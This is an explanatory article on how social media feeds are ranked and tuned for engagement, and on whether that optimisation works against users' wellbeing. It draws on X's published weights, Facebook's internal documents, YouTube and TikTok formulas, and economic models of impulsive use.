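# Engagement optimisation and user wellbeing: the attention economy as misaligned optimisation

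## Attention as a product and engagement as its measure

Most social media services are free to use. The companies that run them earn their money from advertisers, who pay to reach people while they look at other content. Economists and journalists call this trade the attention economy. To keep people looking, the companies use software that predicts what each person will click, watch or reply to, and they tune it to increase that activity. Researchers disagree about how this affects users. Some describe it as misaligned optimisation, which means successfully pursuing a measurable proxy that departs from the interests of the people affected. Others answer that the evidence of harm is thin, or that nobody has said what an aligned feed would look like.

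In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, just as rabbits consume lettuce. A wealth of information therefore creates "a poverty of attention", and somebody has to decide how to allocate the attention available. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages from the essay. Simon thought most of the burden fell on the recipient, and he urged friends to work out what their newspaper cost them when they included the hours spent reading it. The result alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions. He also proposed that a good information system should reduce the time its user has to spend receiving information.

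A social media feed satisfies half of that rule, because it shows each person only a small fraction of what people post. But Simon wanted the filter to save people time, and the feed's owner earns more when they stay longer.

### How attention becomes revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or about 98% (Meta, 2026). Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad. Compared with a year earlier, the number rose 14% and the price 12%, which together account for the 27% growth in Meta's advertising revenue. Daily users grew by only 3%, so the average user saw roughly 11% more ads than a year before, through longer use, denser advertising or both. In the third quarter, the number of ads was 10% higher than a year earlier (Hutchinson, *Meta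 adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*, 2026).

Most people who are online already use social media. DataReportal's *Global social media statistics* (2026) puts the number of social media "user identities" at 5.81 billion at the start of October 2026. This counts accounts more than people, since one person can hold several. By monthly advertising reach, the largest platforms are YouTube (2.77 billion users), TikTok (2.33 billion), Facebook (2.32 billion) and Instagram (1.96 billion). Other measures give a different order. Facebook comes first in surveys that ask internet users what they use, and WhatsApp comes first in logs of the apps people open on their phones. According to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), Meta counted 3.64 billion people a day across all its apps in the third quarter, including people who only send messages.

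The typical user spends 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on social media, including online video, which adds up to more than 16 billion hours a day worldwide. Some of that time has little purpose. In the survey data that AAP's *Digital 2026* summarises, "filling spare time" is the second most common reason for using social media, after keeping in touch with friends and family.

### Recommender systems and engagement

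A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Unlike a search engine, it does not require the user to ask for anything. Facebook's feed, TikTok's "For You" page, the YouTube homepage and the rows of films on Netflix are all recommender systems.

Engagement is the user activity that these systems record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why it became the working measure of success. A company may want revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps some civic good. But these goals don't help the software choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to trace a single choice of post to its effect months later. By contrast,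 users respond to every item within seconds, even if only by scrolling past, and the software can learn from each response. Most large platforms therefore rank posts by how likely the user is to act on them, usually with a weighted sum of several predicted actions.

Commercial incentives push the same way. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is the work of an expert group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened from universities, civil society and industry. It describes how managers reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and how investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. More use also yields more data about each user, which helps companies target advertising and earn more from further use. Meta lists its "ability to retain or increase users and engagement levels" among the uncertainties that investors should consider.

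### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that an organisation optimises in place of the thing it wants. Proxies are unavoidable in any large organisation, and many work well enough. When they fail, they typically do so in the way described by Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities relied on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the familiar wording used here.

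Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose that a click on a video reflects both how much the viewer will value it and how alluring its thumbnail is. While uploaders give little thought to thumbnails, differences in clicks mostly reflect differences in value, so clicks are a useful measure. Once the site ranks by clicks, uploaders discover that a better thumbnail is easier to make than a better video, and the ranking favours videos that are alluring relative to their quality. Clicks go up, but they become a weaker indicator of value. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts that this happened at YouTube before 2012, when it ranked by click-through rate and sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. The company switched to expected watch time, under which a video that someone abandons after a minute gets credit for only that minute. Watch time is a better proxy for value but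 still an imperfect one, since people can watch for a long time and later wish they had not.

How badly a proxy fails depends on how hard people optimise for it and how much it differed from the goal to begin with. Engineers know this, so they add corrections to the core prediction. For example, many feeds deliberately mix topics and sources, because a run of similar posts may hold people's attention today but bore them by next month.

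### Two meanings of "misaligned"

People who call a feed misaligned may be pointing to a conflict of interest or to a faulty metric.

A company has a conflict of interest when it gains from something its user would be better off without. If a woman opens Instagram planning to spend five minutes and stays for fifty, advertisers pay the same for the ads shown in the extra forty-five minutes whether she enjoys that time or regrets it. The software can therefore work exactly as its owner wishes and still leave her worse off.

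A metric is faulty when it rewards something other than what the company intends, and it can then cause harm without anyone at the company wanting it. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by a score it called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family and less from media outlets and brands. By 2019 it had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach.

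Much of the evidence is consistent with either a faulty metric or a conflict of interest. In a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reported that people engage more with posts the closer those posts come to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". If Meta would rather have satisfied users and would change the feed once it knew the full effect on them, the metric is at fault and better measurement would solve most of the problem. If Meta would keep the feed as it is because the engagement is profitable regardless, the pressure to change has to come from outside, through law, competition or a different source of income. Meta tells investors that it puts community growth, engagement and user experience ahead of short-term financial results, and it lists this as a risk to their investment. It does not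 say there what it would do when engagement and user experience conflict.

### Who called feeds misaligned, and who objected

The idea took shape around 2019 and has no single originator. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that the former Google designer Tristan Harris helped to found, had been arguing that people who worry about machines surpassing human abilities overlook a much earlier point, at which technology overwhelms human weaknesses. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a May 2019 post by Vendrov and Nixon, opens with that argument. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do most good. Vendrov and Nixon argued that thousands of engineers were optimising feeds for measures "only weakly correlated with what users care about", and that the problem deserved priority partly as practice for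 aligning more powerful AI. They expected companies to adopt better systems once someone had shown that such systems were practical and profitable, so they saw the problem as a faulty metric much more than a conflict of interest.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a bolder claim in the book *Human Compatible*, also in 2019. He argued that a system that maximises clicks can show people what they already like to click on, but can also get more clicks by changing people so that they are more predictable. Russell repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures, and Computing's *Social media* quotes the passage in which the algorithm learns to modify "the user's mind" to maximise its reward. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* called the claim bold and surprising and asked what supported it. Russell's claim needs more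 support than Vendrov and Nixon's, because a feed could serve people badly for years without changing what they want.

Jonathan Stray, also at Berkeley, brought the language of alignment to people who build these systems. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, describes alignment as making AI systems carry out the intentions of their designers and their users. This definition is convenient for a group that includes company staff, but it passes over cases where designers and users want different things, in which no system can satisfy both.

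Objections came at once, several in the comments under Vendrov and Nixon's post. A commenter they identify as Rohin checked the evidence of harm they had linked and found news articles, a paper on what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper on phones and cognitive capacity that gave no reason to blame recommender systems in particular. Rohin argued that without a clear problem, nobody can be confident that a given change to a feed will do more good than harm. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", though they did not think their main argument depended on it.

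An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender had a different complaint: "I genuinely don't know what this means." People clearly prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random selection. They say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, and if serving them the documentaries makes them cancel, it is unclear which preference was real. Netflix also earns its money from subscriptions rather than hours watched, so its income depends on people thinking the service is worth paying for. Another commenter replied with a personal counterexample, saying they had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because these led them to watch more than they wanted. The commenter proposed, as a minimal standard, that a system is aligned if the user is better off because it exists.

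The engineer's challenge is the more useful of these because it makes clear what critics of feeds need to show. Calling a feed misaligned means claiming that some measure of people's interests, separate from their clicks, is worse when the software optimises for engagement. Researchers have most often used wellbeing as that measure.

### Measuring wellbeing and the size of an effect

Wellbeing means how people feel and how they judge their lives, and researchers measure it mainly by asking them. They often ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. In other studies, they send prompts to people's phones during the day to ask how they feel at that moment. They also use clinical questionnaires about symptoms. On the PHQ-9, a widely used screen for depression, people rate how often each of nine symptoms has troubled them in the past two weeks, for a total score between 0 and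 27. These measures can give different results, as when someone has a tense week online but is still satisfied with their life.

Comparing heavy users with light users reveals little about whether scrolling makes people unhappy, because unhappy people may scroll more, and loneliness or lack of sleep may cause both. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in the treatment. Companies constantly run such experiments as A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen live users. Academics, who cannot alter the product, often run deactivation studies, in which they pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a time. Unlike an A/B test of ranking, a deactivation study removes more than the ranked feed. People who leave Facebook also lose messages, event invitations and baby photographs,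 and Stray and colleagues warn that the effects of social media depend on many design decisions besides the choice of content. A deactivation study can therefore show that a platform harms people without showing that its ranking does.

Because studies use different scales, researchers convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another:

effect in SD = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) ÷ SD of the scores

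If life satisfaction has a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points on the 0-to-10 scale, a treatment that raises the average by 0.2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 SD small and 0.8 SD large, so 0.1 SD is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect this size moves a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. An experiment needs nearly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

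An effect too small for one person to notice can still matter across a large population. Suppose that 10% of users score above the cut-off for probable depression, and that a platform raises everyone's score by 0.1 SD. The share above the cut-off rises to almost 12%, which is about 19 million more people among a billion users. The average change would be the same if one user in ten got worse by a full SD and the other nine did not change, so a researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from the average alone.

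## How a feed is ranked and tuned

Each time someone opens a social media app, the recommender system picks a few dozen posts from many millions. X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example because it has published much of its code. It first published code on 31 March 2023, along with the weights it gave to different kinds of engagement. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published such a formula before. X released a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In August 2026 X added that system's current weights.

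Even published code leaves a lot out. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a 2025 version of the older code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 points where the running software depended on something X had withheld, including the ranking models. All 30 ranking weights in that version were zero because X set the real values elsewhere. The August 2026 release supplied weights for the new system, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

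### One request, step by step

The system first collects candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) puts the number at about 1,500 per request in 2023, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August 2026 code by the blogger JOPR, puts it at a few thousand. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, the system turns each user and each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents learned characteristics, and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

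A ranking model next estimates how likely this user is to take each possible action on each remaining post. Engineers train the model on records of what people did when they saw earlier posts, adjusting it until its probabilities match the outcomes. If it gives 1,000 posts a 5% chance of a like, users should like about 50 of them.

The 2023 model was a neural network with several thousand inputs describing the user, the author and the post. Twitter said it trained the model "to optimize for positive engagement" (quoted in Hootsuite's *Twitter reveals how its recommendation algorithm works*). The 2026 model is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and X adapted it from xAI's Grok. It uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict what they will do with each new post. X (2026) says in the notes to the code that it removed every hand-designed input.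 The system therefore learns what people want almost entirely from what they do, apart from settings such as muted words.

X's notes list fifteen predicted actions. Most are forms of engagement, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, lingering on the post or following its author. Four are signs of annoyance: marking a post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. By August the number had grown to about sixty, according to JOPR.

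The system then combines the predictions into an engagement score:

score = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that this user will take action i on this post, and wᵢ is the weight X gives that action. For a few predictions, such as how many seconds the user will look at the post, pᵢ is an expected amount instead of a probability.

The system then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author. To stop one prolific account from filling the feed, it leaves an author's top post untouched but cuts the second to 62.5% of its score, the third to 43.75%, and later ones further, but never below 25%. For variety, it also passes over posts that closely resemble others near the top, even if that means showing lower-scoring ones. Finally, it selects 50 posts, removes any that break X's rules on matters such as spam and violence, and shows 35 of the rest, with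 advertisements in between.

X designed the model to score each post independently of the others in the batch, which also lets X reuse scores when someone refreshes the feed within three minutes. As a result, the scores don't reflect the combined effect of the posts someone sees. A tenth post about a war gets the same score whether or not nine others sit above it, and only the later adjustments for variety can move it down.

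Other large feeds have the same general structure. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes how Facebook gathers the posts a user could see and then uses thousands of signals to predict which ones will interest them most.

### What the weights do

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the main positive weights from the August release. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) adds the negative weights and the weight on viewing time.

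| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing time | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, and this formula contains no count of the likes or reports a post has already received. Many users misread the weights when X published them, concluding that one report cancels out 468 likes because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. According to a comment in the code, a weight reflects both how rare an action is and how much X cares about it. People almost never report posts, so the predicted chance of a report needs a large weight to have any influence. A one-in-10,000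 chance of a report takes 0.023 off the score, about as much as a one-in-20 chance of a like adds.

Replies are where the published weights changed most visibly. A like counted 0.5 and a repost 1.0 in both 2023 and August 2026, while the weight on a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0. Suppose that the system is comparing two posts for one user, both from accounts the user follows. Post A is a pretty photograph that the user may well like but probably won't answer. Post B is an argument that is less likely to get a like and more likely to get a reply. Ignoring all other actions, the scores are:

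| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.125 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.095 |

The argument ranks first under the old weights and the photograph ranks first under the new ones, although the user's predicted behaviour is the same. The order changes because a given chance of a reply counted 27 times as much as the same chance of a like in 2023, and now counts only 10 times as much as a like. For these two posts, the order flips when the weight on replies drops below 8.

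Later adjustments can reverse the result again. If the photograph comes from a stranger, the 0.75 multiplier lowers its score to 0.094, just below the argument's. If the reader and the argument's author follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts, which raises the argument's score to 0.32. A reply to a post by a mutual follower now counts for more than it did in 2023.

Li and Gao tested how much a change in weights reorders real posts. They rebuilt the 2023 system, ran it on posts from the 2024 US election and then switched to the 2026 weights. The order barely changed, with a correlation of 0.995 between the two rankings. One likely reason is that posts likely to get one kind of engagement are often likely to get others too, so they rank well under many different weightings. The test did not separately examine the extra weight for mutual followers, and election posts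 are an unusual sample, but the result is a good reason not to read too much into any single published weight.

Li and Gao think that adding the predictions together matters more than how each one is weighted. Enough predicted likes can make up for a complete lack of predicted replies, which they call engagement fungibility. They argue that this helps posts linking to unreliable news sites, because those posts attract quick reactions more than considered responses. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies were 33% of the combined replies, reposts and quotes when the link was unreliable, and 46% when it was reliable. In simulations with 2,083 different sets of weights, about three quarters gave posts with unreliable links a larger advantage than before. Treating replies as the thoughtful kind of engagement is debatable, though, and X's own experience with replies is evidence against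 it.

### The company as an optimiser

The ranking model learns its probabilities from data, but staff set the weights. They change the weights often enough that in 2023 Twitter stored them separately from the code. Staff also decide which actions to predict, which posts to filter out, and how the app looks. Large platforms rely on A/B tests for most of these decisions.

An engineer might propose raising the weight on replies from 5 to 6. The company applies the new weight for a random 1% of users and keeps the old one for another 1%. After a week or two, it compares the groups on a list of metrics such as time spent, return visits and advertising revenue. If the target metrics rise and nothing else on the list falls too far, the company applies the change to everyone, and the next test starts from the new version. Bekavac and Mayer found that the settings in X's code can differ between experiment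 groups, which is what outsiders can see of this kind of testing.

Repeated over years, the procedure optimises whatever measures the company puts on the list, even if nobody understands why a change works. If fifty changes each add 0.1% to the time people spend, together they add about 5%, though no one would notice any of them alone. Some of the fifty may have worked by making the feed better and others by making it harder to leave. The company cannot tell which from the test unless it also measures something that distinguishes the two.

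The choice of metrics matters a great deal. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, explains that Twitter had used its experiment platform, Duck Duck Goose, to decide which changes to release. The 2023 code sent that platform metrics on how the service was working for its owner, Elon Musk, and on how changes affected prominent Democrats and Republicans. This suggests that engineers can track almost anything the company asks them to.

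X's recent changes to replies show people intervening when an optimiser goes wrong. In July 2026 the company began to boost posts by mutual followers. Social Media Today quotes Nikita Bier, then head of product, saying that without information about mutual followers the reply section felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) quotes a second reason Bier gave a month later. He said that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts written to make readers angry), and that X knew angry replies brought people more of it. Bier credited a "15x boost" for friends' posts with cutting ragebait by an order of magnitude, but the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which is a fourfold increase.

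If Bier's account is right, the model correctly predicted that people would reply to posts that angered them, and the mistake was treating every reply as a good sign.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook had run into the same difficulty after its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions". When Mark Zuckerberg announced the change that January, he told users to expect to spend less time on Facebook. The company was therefore willing to give up some of that time, at least for a while, in the hope of getting more of another kind of engagement.

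Facebook put the idea into practice by assigning points to each kind of interaction. Hagey and Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal published the values in 2021, drawing on internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the two people were. The documents also showed a less public motive for the change. Comments and original posts had been declining through 2017, and staff worried that people would eventually stop using the service.

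The formula scored hostile comments the same as kind ones, so a long quarrel under a post added many points to the post's score. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had started posting more attacks on their opponents because those posts now reached more people. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers were making similar use of outrage.

Drawing on the same documents, Merrill and Oremus of the Washington Post reported that in 2017 Facebook began counting each reaction emoji, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than a like and so signals more interest. By 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic comments or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of all reactions in 2020 and set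 the angry face's weight to zero that September. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and they were as active on Facebook as before.

That last finding suggests that engagement and users' interests don't always conflict. Facebook removed the points for anger without any measurable loss, so it could have removed them years earlier. The problem here looks like a faulty metric that the company was slow to fix.

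Another episode in the documents looks more like a conflict of interest. Facebook's score gave extra credit to posts that were predicted to set off long chains of comments and reshares. Staff had found that removing this credit for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false claims, and they wanted to remove it for other topics too. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg opposed going that far, and the company would not make the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. That metric had started as a proxy for friendly conversation, but the company was now using it to judge proposed changes, including those meant to fix the metric itself.

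### Viewing time at YouTube and TikTok

Video services can measure interest by how long a user watches, which requires nothing of the user except to keep watching. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks and set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, about ten times the level then. It reached that goal in 2016.

Engineers at YouTube explained how the ranking worked in a 2016 paper, *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. They trained a model to tell videos that people had clicked from videos that people had seen offered and ignored, but they counted each click in proportion to the seconds watched. The odds that such a model learns for a video are roughly:

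odds = total seconds watched ÷ number of times people ignored the video

If YouTube offers a video 1,000 times and 20 people click on it and watch for 300 seconds each, the odds are 6,000 ÷ 980, or 6.1. This is close to the average viewing time per offer, 6.0 seconds, and it stays close as long as users ignore most offers. Another video with a more attractive thumbnail might get 50 clicks that last 60 seconds each. Its odds are 3,000 ÷ 950, or 3.2, so it ranks lower despite getting more than twice as many clicks. The paper adds that engineers kept adjusting the final ranking through live A/B tests, because results on stored data did not always predict what users would do.

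TikTok combines viewing time with other actions. An internal document that Ben Smith described in the New York Times in 2021 gave a simplified version of its formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playing time) × V(playing time) + P(play) × V(play)

P stands for a predicted probability, E for an expected amount and V for the value TikTok places on each. X uses the same weighted sum with different notation. According to the document, the company's ultimate aim was to add daily users, and it pursued this through retention (whether people come back) and time spent.

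Viewing time can be involuntary, as when people stare at a car crash. Likes and replies mostly avoid this weakness because they require a decision. When Twitter released its formula in 2023, Narayanan praised it for apparently leaving out involuntary signals, since optimising for them promotes "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking".

X now includes them. The weight is only 0.004 per second, but a prediction in seconds can be much larger than a probability, which can't exceed 1. A predicted viewing time of 30 seconds adds 0.12 to a post's score, almost as much as everything else contributed to post A in the example above. JOPR warns against treating the weights as simple exchange rates, because the result also depends on how the model scales its predictions. Still, viewing time could well be one of the larger terms for long posts and videos.

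### How much use better ranking adds

Meta regularly tells investors how much its improved recommendations increase use of its apps. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said they had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, Meta's rival to X, by 10% in the third quarter. In January 2026 the company reported that changes to Facebook's ranking and design had raised views of ordinary posts and videos by 7% in the fourth quarter. It said these changes had also produced the largest quarterly revenue gain from Facebook product changes in two years.

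For someone who spends an hour a day on Facebook, 5% is three minutes. The increase could come from better and more relevant recommendations, as Zuckerberg says, or from a feed that has become harder to put down. Meta expects further gains. Bekavac and Mayer quote Zuckerberg on the company's work to merge large language models with the recommender systems behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising.

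### Where a measure of wellbeing could enter

A company could add a question about people's interests at two points in this process. It could predict the answer for each post and give that prediction a weight, or it could ask users in an A/B test and use their answers to help decide which changes to keep.

Some platforms already survey users about single posts. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and trains a model on the answers to estimate how other viewers would have answered. But none of the fifteen predictions in X's notes is of a survey answer. The closest is the chance that someone will mark a post "not interested", which identifies posts that people reject but misses those they finish and then wish they had skipped.

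Even a good satisfaction rating is an incomplete measure of wellbeing. People can be glad they watched each of forty videos and still regret staying up until two in the morning. The ranking model scores each post in isolation, so its scores leave out effects on the person that build up over an evening or a month.

An A/B test can show how a change to the ranking affects how people feel, because it compares whole groups of people who have used different versions of the feed. But the effect of any single change is probably very small. If it were 0.01 SD, an experiment would need nearly 160,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, a hundred times as many as for an effect of 0.1 SD. An academic couldn't run an experiment that large, but Meta could. If only one user in a hundred answered, Meta would have to ask about 16 million people per group, which is less than 0.5% of its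 daily users.

Other difficulties are harder to overcome with numbers. The people who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them, and a two-week test will miss anything that takes months to develop. The company would also have to decide how much viewing time to give up for a given improvement in wellbeing. Every test automatically measures time and revenue in units managers already use, but someone has to argue for including wellbeing and then for each change that costs money.

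## Why people can use a feed more and be worse off

A serious economic defence of tuning feeds for engagement is that people choose how to spend their time and usually know their own interests better than critics do. If a new ranking leads someone to spend ten more minutes on Facebook, then on this view they preferred that to anything else they could have done with the time. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose. If that inference holds for feeds, engagement is a good measure of users' interests and there is little misalignment to explain.

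### The case for trusting what people do

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Because most social media is free, economists estimate its surplus by finding out how much money people would want to give up a platform. In the Brookings Institution policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) cite estimates that individual platforms generate from $50 billion to more than $300 billion of surplus a year in the United States. Spread over all 254 million Americans who use social media, that is about $200 to $1,200 each.

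Personalised ranking can add to such benefits. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller list shown to everyone. Personalisation produced substantial consumer surplus, though some people gained much more than others.

*Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) explains in theory when this should happen. In its model, an item's worth to a person depends partly on a quality that everyone values and partly on how well the item suits that person's tastes. A public ranking helps people find items with the shared quality, but only personal recommendations can help them find items that suit their own tastes, so personalisation adds most where tastes differ most. Tastes in social media posts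 differ a great deal. For example, a photograph of a newborn may be the best thing in a grandmother's feed but interest almost no one else.

The defence is weakest where it assumes that people benefit from what they choose. Uğurel and Yabe list several reasons why choices are an imperfect guide to benefit: people give in to temptation, settle for the first acceptable option when they are mentally overloaded, and keep up habits after better alternatives appear. These problems apply to shopping and eating as well as to feeds. Engagement can still be a useful measure, but a company needs to know when more of it means that people are better off and when it means that they are worse off.

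### Impulse, deliberation and "moreish" content

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan illustrate the problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

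Their mathematical model puts a feed in the host's place. They assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, but can observe only how long people stay. This assumption rules out a conflict of interest, so any harm in the model comes from a faulty metric.

The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts first to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without making a decision. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to leave. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there.

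Three properties of the content determine what happens. Value (v) is how much the deliberate self gets from an item, on average, while it is still interested. Span (s) is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another. Moreishness (q) is the probability that an item carries the user on to the next by impulse. The model also needs W, the worth of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes. (The paper itself uses q for span and p for moreishness.) On average, a visit then works out as follows:

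items seen = 1 ÷ (1 − s) + q ÷ (1 − q)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − s) − W × q ÷ (1 − q)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the deliberate self wanted. The second covers the rest of the visit, when the user gets nothing from the content and loses W on every item. A user who foresees a negative net benefit doesn't open the app.

In the simplest case, the user comes for one thing, such as a friend's wedding video, so span is zero. Watching the video is worth 3 more than the time it takes. Every further item wastes time worth 0.25.

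| Moreishness (q) | Items seen, on average | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −1.75 |

At q = 0.9, the user sees the wedding video and nine items they didn't want, for a net benefit of 3 − 9 × 0.25 = 0.75. Engagement is five times as high as at q = 0.5, but the user has lost almost three quarters of the benefit. A company that judged the change by an A/B test on session length would consider it a large improvement.

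At q = 0.95 the visit does more harm than good, and only a user who fails to foresee this would open the app. The user breaks even at 13 items, when q is about 0.92. If the company raised moreishness in small steps, sessions would lengthen steadily to 13 items and then the user would quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the feed that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

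So revealed preference still holds in a weak form. If users foresee what will happen, their choice to open the app shows that they are no worse off than they would be without it. It doesn't show that they gain much, or that a longer visit is better than a shorter one. A feed can leave people worse off than having no feed only if something else goes wrong, such as users failing to foresee its effects.

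More engagement can also make users better off. Suppose moreishness is zero and span is 0.5, so the user often wants a second video and sometimes a third. They again see 2 items on average, but their net benefit is 6, more than twice the 2.75 they got from 2 items when they watched the second on impulse. Average session length is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell them apart.

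Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If the value of the wanted item rises by 0.1 for each 0.1 increase in moreishness, the user does best at q = 0.5, with 2 items and a net benefit of 3.25. Engagement and benefit rise together up to that point. Beyond it, benefit falls while engagement keeps rising to a peak of about 17 items, where the benefit is again zero. A company could therefore have good evidence from its early years that engagement tracked satisfaction and still be wrong to rely on that evidence later.

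Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for users than the best content available only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and lower value, like a series of instructional videos where one short one would have done. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The second condition is unlikely to hold for a feed that mixes wedding videos with advertisements and quarrels between strangers.

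A company could find out what kind of content it has by surveying people after their visits and checking whether longer visits leave them more satisfied. It could also ask how long people had wanted to stay and subtract that from how long they stayed. This difference, sometimes called regretful use, indicates how moreish the content is, but it would make a poor target because someone who never opens the app has no regretful use.

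The model isn't based on data, and the numbers in the example are invented, so we can't use it to estimate how moreish Instagram is. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones, which decides the Netflix engineer's question about documentaries and crime shows. The assumption seems right for someone who regrets staying up until two in the morning, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys crime shows and merely thinks they ought to prefer documentaries.

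### Can users train the feed themselves?

Since a recommender system learns from behaviour, a determined user might teach it by ignoring tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to find out what this requires. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are absorbing and distracting. Once the listener starts one of these songs, impulse determines how long they keep listening.

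Suppose the listener plays ten tracks when they accept the singer's songs and four when they accept calm music. A system that maximises listening will keep offering the singer unless the listener turns those songs down more than 60% of the time, because calm music produces more listening only above that rate. Each time the listener refuses, they miss a song they would have enjoyed somewhat but help to improve later recommendations. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Others end up serving the algorithm's objective, and people may have to look a long way ahead to avoid this.

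A small signal that takes effort and brings no immediate reward, such as an extra click, shortens the horizon considerably. X's "not interested" button is one example. But Shirali assumes that the algorithm responds in the best possible way to what users do, and real systems may respond less reliably.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

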